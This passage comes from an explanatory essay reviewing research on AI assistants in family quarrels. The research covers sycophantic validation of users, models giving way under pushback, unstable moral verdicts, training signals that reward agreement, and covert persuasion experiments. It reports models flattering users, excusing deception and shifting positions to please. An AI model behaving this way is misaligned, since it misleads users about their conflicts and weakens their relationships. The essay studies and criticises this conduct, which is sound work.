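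The most relevant section for Daniel is "Seek the truth together", which contains the rules on neutrality, steering, honesty and sycophancy. In a sample run included with the code, OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals* gives GPT-4o mini, a small older model, 66.7% on this section and 62.2% overall. The run used only one reply per conversation, whereas the results in the table come from 20. It suggests that the model followed these rules about as badly as the other rules, but current models may have quite different weaknesses.

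Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how often each situation arises or how much it matters. The suite also averages fewer than three test conversations per point, too few to examine any single rule precisely, so a model could score 87% overall and still take the user's side in most family quarrels.

Ahmed and colleagues, who were outside the companies, tested the companies' models. They had GPT-4.1 write test questions for each rule in the three documents and kept 20 per rule. Three models, including GPT-4.1, then judged whether the replies complied. The main measure was how often a model followed its own company's rules, as judged by that company's model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 84% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 64%. For GPT-4.1, the study gives 74% in one place and 79% in another.

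These figures don't show how often the models break the rules in ordinary use, because the study used questions chosen to produce both good and bad replies. The documents and models are also old. Anthropic's document was a 2023 constitution, not the one Rozenshtein discusses, and Google's rules were for a different chatbot. Still, the study gives a reason not to assume that each new model follows the rules better. GPT-4o followed OpenAI's rules more closely than the newer GPT-4.1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed Anthropic's more closely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

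OpenAI's models tended to be better than others at presenting varied political opinions and at refusing without sounding judgemental. Claude models followed OpenAI's rules well overall, but their refusals were often long and could come across as preachy. GPT-4.1 broke a rule on realistic optimism by making guarantees it couldn't back up. An assistant would make the same mistake if it promised Daniel that his parents will forgive him.

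Both tests use AI models as judges, which can be unreliable. Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly favoured their own replies when judging by their own companies' rules. They also found that small ambiguities in a rule's wording could lead a judge to fail a reply that followed the rule's intent. "Without taking a stance" is ambiguous in this way, so judges might disagree about whether a reply that calls Daniel's remark to his mother unkind should fail for taking sides.

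*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds significant gaps in the public evidence on whether models follow their specifications. Some of that evidence comes from observing models and some from knowing how developers work. One gap that affects family disagreements is how models behave in long conversations. If Daniel objects to a balanced first reply and adds another story about his mother, a test made of short exchanges won't show whether the assistant gives in. Guo and Wolfe plan to add longer conversations to their test.

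## What happens when an assistant takes the user's side

Daniel tells an assistant about the phone call that ended with his father hanging up. In his account, he calmly explained why he won't have the baby baptised, and his father lost his temper. The assistant replies that Daniel did nothing wrong and that his father was being unreasonable.

All three views are meant to prevent this reply. A frank friend would want to know more before saying it, a neutral adviser wouldn't say it at all, and an assistant trying to explain the father's side would have begun differently. Models still give replies like it fairly often, so it matters how much harm these replies do.

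### How much a one-sided account is worth

Suppose that half of the people who bring a quarrel to an assistant are in the right, and that they tell a story that favours them 90% of the time. People in the wrong do so 70% of the time, because they leave things out, remember selectively or don't notice what they did. These figures are invented, but they show that a favourable story can be weak evidence, since hearing one raises the chance that the user is in the right from 50% to only about 56%.

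Out of 200 users, 100 are in the right, and 90 of them tell a favourable story. The other 100 are in the wrong, and 70 of them tell one too. The assistant therefore hears 160 favourable stories, 90 of them from users who are in the right, so Daniel's favourable story raises the chance that he is in the right from 50% to about 56%.

The result depends mostly on how many people in the wrong can give a favourable account of themselves. If only 10% could, Daniel's account would raise the chance that he is in the right to 90%. But most people can make themselves look reasonable when they describe a quarrel, even without lying.

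The 40 unfavourable stories are more informative. Only 10 of them come from people in the right, so hearing one lowers the chance that the user is in the right from 50% to 25%. A specific admission against the user's interest is better evidence still. If Daniel mentions that he called his mother's faith a fairy tale, the assistant can be nearly sure that he did, because people seldom invent things that make them look bad. The father's own words in full and facts that both sides accept also count for more than a favourable story. The assistant can also ask Daniel what his father would say Daniel has left out.

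More stories of the same kind add much less than they seem to, because they all come from one person who is still angry, and someone who can tell one such story can usually tell five. If Daniel describes five occasions on which his father was unreasonable, and the assistant treats each as independent evidence with the same 90-to-70 ratio, it will put the chance that Daniel is in the right at 78%, which is too high.

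Daniel can make a similar mistake about the assistant. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how even a perfectly rational user can be misled by assuming that an AI is giving a fair sample of the evidence when it is picking examples that fit what the user already thinks. The user counts each example as independent support and grows more certain without getting any closer to the truth. When the assistant tells Daniel that his father was unreasonable, it is mostly repeating Daniel's own account, though it seems like a second opinion.

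None of this bears on whether parents should baptise babies, because the answer to that doesn't depend on who shouted.

### Experiments with flattering and critical AI

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models affirm users and how this affects people. They studied social sycophancy, meaning excessive affirmation of the user's actions, views or self-image, rather than agreement with false factual claims. A model can be sycophantic in this way even while contradicting the user, as when someone types "I think I did something wrong" and it answers "You did what's right for you".

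The researchers tested 11 models from March to August 2025, using three sets of prompts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the models in a preprint with the same title: GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and seven open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen.

The first set held 3,027 general requests for advice, each with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist. The human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' average was about 48 percentage points higher. The paper's headline, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, seems to describe this gap. The figures cover only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the action, which for a typical model was fewer than a third of its replies to these questions. The preprint reports the same pattern when the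 researchers count the rest in other ways. (ELEPHANT, a related benchmark, also looks at replies that accept the user's framing without question.)

The second set held 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, all chosen because the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. This is worrying, but some of it may reflect poor judgement rather than flattery, because a model that chose at random would also side with the writer about half the time.

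The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Models endorsed the act in 47% of replies, again counting only those that took a clear side.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post whose writer the community had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict from their past, such as a time they had excluded someone or interfered in someone else's business, and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they thought they were in the right and their repair intention, meaning their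 willingness to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, after flattery compared with criticism | Repair intention, after flattery compared with criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
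| Real past conflict, in a live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The effects are smaller when the conflict is the participant's own, perhaps because people have already made up their minds about it. Participants' messages to the other person showed the same pattern as the ratings, with 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologising or admitting fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may partly explain the difference.

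### Why people trusted the flattery

Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model's competence and integrity more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

Some of this is vanity, since people like to think of themselves as decent and are grateful to anyone who agrees. But many participants also called the flattering model "objective", "fair" or "honest", about as often as other participants said this of the critical one. Stanford (2026) suggests that the models' wording helps hide the flattery, because the models rarely tell users outright that they are right. One user asked whether he was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Because this sounds like analysis,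 a user could easily miss that it excuses the lie.

In the second experiment, flattery had a larger effect on participants who thought the adviser was more objective, so the appearance of objectivity seems to make the problem worse. Participants trusted a reply more when they believed a person had written it, but it swayed them just as much when they believed an AI had.

Telling people to be sceptical may not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering AI about a real conflict. Some saw a warning banner throughout the chat, and the bluntest version said that the AI might validate them even when they were wrong and that this had harmed people's relationships. The explicit warnings slightly lowered trust in the AI but made no reliable difference to how strongly people felt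 they were in the right or to their intention to repair the relationship. Daniel could know that assistants flatter people and still come away surer that his father was to blame.

### What the experiments compared

The researchers told the critical model in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it wasn't a neutral baseline. The experiment shows how differently a flatterer and a critic can influence people, but not how much the flatterer changed their responses compared with using no AI. Some of the difference may come from the critic talking people into apologising.

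Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because participants often read neutral replies as approval. This is a problem for the second view. If Daniel says his father was unreasonable and the assistant lists considerations without addressing that claim, Daniel may assume it agrees.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did test a neutral AI in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, using a second model to strip the validating language from each reply. In their study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering AI didn't make people blame the other person more, or take that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral AI. Blaming someone is different from intending to repair the relationship, so this doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues. But it suggests that a single chat does less harm than the comparison with a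 harsh critic implies.

Repeated chats may do a different sort of harm. The longest of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies divided 1,364 people among a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one and no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. By the end, users of the flattering AI were less satisfied with their real-world social contacts than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people. They also felt nearly as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. The difference in satisfaction is small, and nobody knows whether it grows over months or levels off. Still, Daniel may find his parents less satisfying to talk to if he is used to an AI that always seems to understand him at once.

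The best evidence that flattery is less harmful than people fear comes from economics. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people choices from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with an AI, which flattered them and offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, people who started with opposite leanings ended up closer together after talking to the AI than similarly opposed people who decided without it. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the reverse. An AI told to flatter more brought people together less, but it didn't leave them further apart than having no AI.

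Conlon and Schwardmann think the AI helped because it supplied information, even if the information was slanted. This probably applies to some parts of a family dispute but not others. Lena could still learn about door alarms and paid night care from a flattering assistant, and this might change her plans. But the assistant's only information about whether Marco is selfish comes from her.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues have other limits. Participants reported their intentions straight after one conversation, and nobody checked whether anyone later apologised. All the participants lived in the United States, and the Reddit verdicts reflect the norms of one online community. The commercial models tested are now several generations old.

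Another objection is that people flatter each other too, so highly rated comments from strangers may be the wrong standard. Daniel's best friend might well have told him that his father was being unreasonable. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised this objection in a letter to Science, which Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human comparison is right, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once. They defend the comparison with disinterested strangers because many people expect an outside opinion from AI. That seems fair here, since the people who went to an AI because their friends always agreed with them weren't looking for more automatic agreement.

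### Anthropic's study of real conversations

In several of these experiments, the researchers had instructed the model to flatter. Anthropic instead studied Claude's conversations with real users. From a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, it kept those from distinct users and used an automatic classifier to pick out about 38,000 requests for personal guidance. It then used a second classifier to detect sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly.

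Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Daniel's question falls under both. Relationships come up more often than spirituality, and by these figures account for about a third of the sycophantic conversations in the sample. Sometimes Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong. In other conversations, it helped users read romantic interest into friendly behaviour because they had asked it to.

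These percentages aren't comparable with the 51% for Reddit posts, because Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose writers were in the wrong, and many of Claude's users presumably weren't.

Anthropic attributes much of the problem to pushback, when a user objects to what the assistant has just said. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

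Pushback can't be the whole explanation, though. If those two rates held in every domain, the extra pushback would bring the figure for relationships to about 11%, not 25%. The link between pushback and sycophancy also comes partly from how sycophancy is measured, since a model can only fail to hold its position if somebody challenges it. Users' one-sided accounts, which Anthropic also mentions, may matter more, since a user who asks about a career rarely describes someone for Claude to side against.

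Anthropic then tried to train the behaviour out. It identified how users push back, such as by criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail, and built artificial conversations about relationships around these tactics. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution. Anthropic then stress-tested the next two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It gave them the opening parts of real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and presented the earlier replies as their own. This makes it harder to change course, because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation.

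Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and it also improved in other domains. In one example, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This answer is good because it distinguishes the texts themselves from the user's worry about them.

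The company says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the models. Some of the improvement may also come from how the conversations were chosen. If a test consists of cases that earlier models got wrong, a new model can do better just by making different mistakes. Claude models did the grading, Claude's users aren't typical of people in general, and the transcripts don't include what anyone did after closing the chat. Still, the results suggest that a developer can reduce the problem if it tries.

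### Why models take the user's side

Training on users' approval is the most obvious reason an assistant takes the user's side, and OpenAI partly blamed it for the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Changes involving memory and fresher data, which had looked beneficial on their own, may also have contributed. According to *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's explanation, the new feedback signals weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

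*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between AI replies, which developers use in training. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the gap was often widest where agreement was appropriate. The worst result came from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies. The agreeable reply had a 23.4-point advantage there when a moral or interpersonal claim deserved correction. In Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values, it had a slight disadvantage on such claims. Users' votes may therefore be an especially poor guide in the conversations where Daniel is most likely to want agreement.

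Users like flattery only up to a point. In research by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to keep talking to the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them, not because its advice was more useful. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. A developer that wanted to please its users would apparently have no reason to add flattery and little reason to remove what is already there.

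Developers also use AI models to grade replies during training, and well-meant instructions to the grader can backfire. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on 20 sets of criteria like these agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, against 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values that were likely to produce it. It is still a warning for anyone training an assistant in moral empathy, because carelessly written criteria could reward sympathy for Daniel even in a reply that leaves out his father.

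Personalisation after training makes the problem worse. Across 14 models, a one-paragraph profile of the user placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. An assistant that remembers Daniel left the church in his twenties may therefore be quicker to agree with him about his parents.

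Long conversations have a smaller effect, which seems to depend on their content. A long exchange about science and coding slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, while long personal conversations raised it by about 2 points, even when they came from a different user. The user's manner mattered more. Models agreed inappropriately with 34% of claims from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from users who seemed open to it. Daniel might get a more honest answer if he wrote, "Tell me if I'm being unfair to him."

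*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the problem could persist even if nobody rewarded agreement. People check an answer less carefully when it is close to what they already believed, so a model does best by tilting its answers toward those beliefs. Daniel could check the assistant's opinion of the phone call by asking his mother, who may have been in the room, but he is least likely to ask her if the assistant has just told him he was right.

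### Support, and users who are right

The most sympathetic defence of taking the user's side is that hurt people need support before they can think about anything else. Meng also warns in a letter that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic. When Daniel types "My father hung up on me. I feel sick", he doesn't need to be told that one-sided accounts are unreliable.

But an assistant can sympathise with Daniel without endorsing his account, as it did when Tom complained about the sausages. In the first of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm, friendly tone had no significant effect on whether people felt they were in the right or intended to repair the relationship, but the content of the reply had a large effect. The assistant can therefore be warm towards Daniel as long as it doesn't also say that his father was unreasonable.

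It is less clear whether users would find this as comforting. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants got considerably more emotional support from the flattering AI than from the neutral one. But the neutral AI had its validating language removed, perhaps including some ordinary sympathy, so the study didn't test an assistant that comforts people without taking their side. Despite the extra support, users of the flattering AI felt no better understood by other people after three weeks than users of the neutral one, and their general mood was no better.

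The other defence is that some users are right. Half of them are in the invented calculation, and an assistant that doubted every story would fail them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat agreement with a valid claim as correct, and a strong challenge to one as a mistake. Low intention to repair the relationship isn't always a bad sign either. In the scenario experiments, other people had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so an apology was probably due. But the real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, and some participants whom the critical AI made more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. One of the three questions about repair asked whether participants should change certain aspects of themselves, and the right answer may be no for someone who has put up with years of unfair treatment.

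An assistant can agree with a user without reservation when the answer doesn't depend on the other person's account. If Lena asks whether it is selfish to want one full night's sleep a week, the assistant can tell her it isn't, because nothing Marco could add would change that.

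## How reliable models' moral verdicts are and how far they sway users

Most of Lena's questions are harder than that one. If she asks whether her promise still binds her, a frank answer helps only if the model judges such questions well and she weighs the answer before acting on it. There is a fair amount of evidence that people often don't weigh the answers they get.

### Models compared with a Reddit forum

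Researchers often grade a model's moral verdicts against those of the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. The models Cheng and colleagues tested did badly by this standard, siding with about half of the writers whom the forum had blamed. Models also disagree with each other. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) found that two models gave the same verdict on the same post about 71% of the time on average. When two models disagree on a post, at least one of them must also disagree with the forum's verdict.

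A forum majority is a poor guide to what is right, though. Like the assistant, the commenters have read only the poster's side. They are also just the people who happen to use the forum, and members of Daniel's old church would vote differently on his refusal. If he posted about the phone call, commenters could reasonably judge whether he had been rude. But a large majority for leaving his son unbaptised would only show which view is popular there. The forum also clears posters more often than it blames them, so a model that told every user they were in the right could score quite well.

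Close agreement on average can hide large errors too. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, with 940 people who rated 60 good, bad and neutral situations. The models' ratings rose and fell with people's but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better, and bad acts as worse, than people did. A model like that might correctly tell Daniel that calling his mother's faith a fairy tale was unkind, but greatly overstate how unkind it was.

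Contested moral questions have no agreed answers to grade a model against, but researchers can check whether its verdict stays the same when nothing important in the case has changed. Passing this check doesn't make a verdict right, since a model could give the same wrong verdict every time.

### How easily a verdict changes

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran this check on 2,939 posts from early 2025. They had one AI model rewrite the posts while keeping the quarrel the same. Then they asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B who was at fault. On a smaller sample, they varied how they asked the question.

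| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same post, three times) | 8% |
| A trivial detail | 7.5% |
| An added cue, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 11% |
| The same story in the first person, without the forum's jargon | 21% |
| The same story in the third person | 27% |
| The model had to explain itself before giving a verdict | 23% |
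| The model got only the story, with no instructions to judge it | 55% |

Trivial details affected the model's verdicts no more than repeating the question did. The point of view affected them considerably, even though it adds no new information about who did what.

The last figure is partly a product of the method. Another AI had to sort the models' free-form advice into the forum's categories, and two people who tried the same task agreed on only 66% of the replies. But the direction of the change is clear. The models blamed the writer alone in 38% of cases when they had to give a verdict first, but in only 9% when they received just the story, where they mostly offered support and practical advice. Daniel will type his story into an ordinary chat, so he will probably get a lenient reply. A test that forces a model to choose a label therefore overstates how likely it is to tell him that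 he was wrong.

Small changes of tone can unexpectedly change models' verdicts. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, this kind of self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the writer by about 2 percentage points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, by contrast, found that models agreed more with users who seemed closed to disagreement. The difference may come from the instructions, since models told to judge seem to treat self-defence as suspicious.

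Verdicts changed most often where the moral question was most open. When a model's first verdict was that no one was at fault, it changed in 30% of cases by one figure in the paper and 54% by another, compared with 9% when the first verdict was that the other person was at fault. Lena and Marco's quarrel over the promise could well be judged "no one at fault", so a model's verdict on it is likely to be unstable. Models that reason at length before answering still changed 19% of their verdicts when only the way of asking changed.

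### Leanings in the answers

Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to favour inaction in moral dilemmas and to answer "no". Because of the tendency to answer "no", Lena could get opposite advice on the same day, depending on how she words her question. "No" is approval if she asks, "Is it wrong to move Mum into a home?", but advice against the move if she asks, "Should I move Mum into a home?" The tendency to favour inaction, like delay, suits Marco and Daniel.

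A model's verdict may also depend on who the people in the story are. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) varies the pronouns, names and groups in a situation and asks models whether it is fair. It cites GenMO, an earlier set of paired stories differing only in the main character's gender, which revealed systematic gender bias in models' moral opinions. A model with such a bias might hold Lena to a different standard from a son in her position, which would be a serious fault in a dispute about who looks after a parent.

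None of these studies measured whether models favour one culture's or religion's view of family duties. Rozenshtein's remarks about the Western values in Claude's constitution are a reason to suspect they do. But the constitution's emphasis on autonomy doesn't show how often Claude would side with Lena over Marco, or with Daniel over his parents.

### When models give way in an argument

Suppose an assistant tells Daniel he was unkind to his mother, and he objects. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) studied when models revise a moral judgement and when they keep it. They gave eight models 78 dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm to others. Each model answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then argued for a different answer and measured how the model's probabilities for the seven answers shifted.

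In the study, models moved more readily towards answers close to their own. They moved 30 to 50% of the way towards a position one or two steps away when given an argument for it, but only 7 to 24% of the way if it was four or more steps away. Differences in the quality of the arguments explained little of this. So an assistant might soften "you were unkind" to "you were a bit blunt" quite easily, but resist saying that Daniel did nothing wrong. The study didn't test whether a user could lead it to that answer through a series of small objections.

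How often a model changed its position also depended on whose opinion the prompt claimed to present. GPT-4o switched to a position it hadn't preferred 91% of the time when the prompt presented that position as its own earlier answer, 44% when it was presented as the user's and 17% when it was presented as another AI's. Newer models switched much less often, with GPT-5.4 adopting its own supposed earlier answer only 12% of the time. In a third experiment, a model debated each dilemma with three copies of itself. The more capable models generally kept their view when two of the three copies opposed it, and several weakened only when all three did.

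Wang and Koch point out that who holds a view, how close they are to the user and how many others agree aren't evidence that the view is right. The assistant has a reason to reconsider if Daniel replies, "I only said it after she called my wife a heathen", but not if he replies, "That's a bit harsh, and my friends agree".

The models often gave confident verdicts, although none of the dilemmas had an agreed answer. GPT-5.4's preferred answer was at one end of the scale in 63% of them. On a sample of the dilemmas, two rewordings of the story changed a model's preferred answer in a quarter to a half of cases, although the models still ranked the dilemmas in much the same order. An assistant that sounds certain about Lena's promise might well give a different answer if she reworded her question.

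### How people rate the advice

People nevertheless tend to think well of models' moral advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The New York Times's column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated the advice on 50 of the column's dilemmas. Raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and the differences were significant on almost every measure except nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

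These ratings show that readers liked the advice, not that it was right. Appiah writes for newspaper readers who may enjoy an unexpected argument, while GPT-4o produces smooth, considerate prose for almost anyone. A dispute about an earlier experiment suggests that such differences in style can affect ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral explanations without knowing who had written them, and they rated GPT-4's higher than those by university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that writing style accounts for the difference. *A moral Turing test* (2026) found no overall difference in how much people agreed with justifications by humans and by models.

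People trust a moral adviser less when they know it is an AI. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, more than 2,600 people in four studies trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, even when both gave the same advice. But this distrust only weakly protects them from being swayed.

### How far the advice moves people

The first well-known experiment used ChatGPT two weeks after its release. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against. They then showed one of these answers to Americans who were considering the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or, in another version, pushes a stranger into its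 path. They analysed responses from 767 people after dropping well over half of the sample for failing to recall who had advised them or what the advice was.

The advice shifted people's judgements in both versions, and in the one with the stranger it reversed the majority view. The effect was about as strong when people knew that the advice came from a chatbot. Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Some of them must have been wrong, because the judgements they said they would have made also depended on the advice they had read. Daniel could also be swayed by a chatbot and still be sure that he had made up his own mind.

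Everyday dilemmas are more informative than whether to push a stranger off a bridge, because few people ever face that choice. Landes and colleagues used several everyday dilemmas, including the one about the laptop promised to an uncle. In their first experiment, 189 people read advice by GPT-4o that recommended either the selfish or the generous option. Some believed that "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy" had written it. On a 100-point scale, the selfish advice left people about 13 points more selfish than the generous advice did. People rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but advice attributed to him was no more persuasive.

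In the second experiment, 490 people first tried an AI adviser that gave either sensible or ridiculous advice. When asked about lazy teammates, for example, the ridiculous one suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Both advisers then gave the same reasonable-sounding advice about a dilemma, and it swayed people equally whichever one they had tried. The researchers had picked two dilemmas in which the advice had already proved persuasive, so the size of the effect may not be typical, but it is still surprising that a bad track record made no difference. Even if Lena's assistant has been wrong about door alarms, she may be no more careful with its advice about promises.

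Adding reasons doesn't seem to make advice more persuasive. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested 1,269 people and found that a bare recommendation worked as well as a reasoned one, as it had for the laptop. They suspect that people take advice as an easy way out of a dilemma. Lena has been arguing with herself for weeks and may take advice for the same reason.

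Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice had about as much effect as an expert's, but it didn't change some decisions, including those based on negative emotions. So Daniel may be harder to sway while he is still furious with his father.

A real conversation could sway people more than a block of text. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise, with an AI that tried to change their minds. Some thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to persuade it, and so were more easily persuaded. This may not carry over to moral questions. If it does, Lena may accept an argument from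 the assistant that she would have disputed at length if Marco had made it.

### Whether people act on it

Moving a slider in an experiment has no consequences for the participant. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, looked instead at what people did after talking to an AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

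Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had talked about hobbies, which suggests that many people follow, or say they follow, whatever a chatbot proposes. Among people who discussed relationships, about 71% said they had followed the advice. People followed advice with serious consequences no less often than trivial advice, and even among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following it. Yet those who had discussed a problem were no better off than the control group.

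The study relied on what people said they had done, and its filter removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Most of the advice was probably practical, such as how to start a difficult conversation, so the study doesn't show that 71% of people would obey a moral verdict. But it also doesn't show that people become more careful when more is at stake. Religious believers were more likely than others to follow the advice, so Daniel's mother might take her own assistant more seriously than he takes his. Giving the model personal information also slightly raised the share of people who followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

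### Open and hidden persuasion

An assistant could also influence people without giving a verdict, by leaning slightly the same way in every conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on an economic policy, universal basic income. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use an assistant built on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For eight weeks, one group's assistant slipped in arguments against the user's position whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an ordinary assistant, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

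The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

This is reassuring about politics but less so about families. The hidden arguments had little effect partly because there was seldom a chance to make them, and 40% of the people meant to receive them never did. Lena brings up the care home herself and may come back to it every night for a month, so an assistant doesn't need to wait for a chance to sway her.

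An AI's open arguments can be very persuasive. In four experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Its advantage seemed to come from producing more information faster, since coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A frank sentence from an assistant that isn't trying to win is much milder. But if Lena keeps asking "why?", the assistant can keep giving reasons after she is too tired to question them.

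*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI lowered people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but didn't raise it even when the AI was trying to. If the same holds in family disagreements, a critical assistant may change users' minds more than a flattering one would.

### Conditional verdicts and neutral lists

A conditional verdict is worth giving only if it is stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that when a model gave varying answers to an unchanged post, its verdict was also more likely to change when someone reworded the post. A developer could therefore have the model answer Lena's question several times before it replies, including a version written in the third person, and give a verdict only if the answers agree. If they don't, the assistant can tell her that its answer depends on how the story is told, which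 may lead her to talk to Marco again instead of asking another chatbot.

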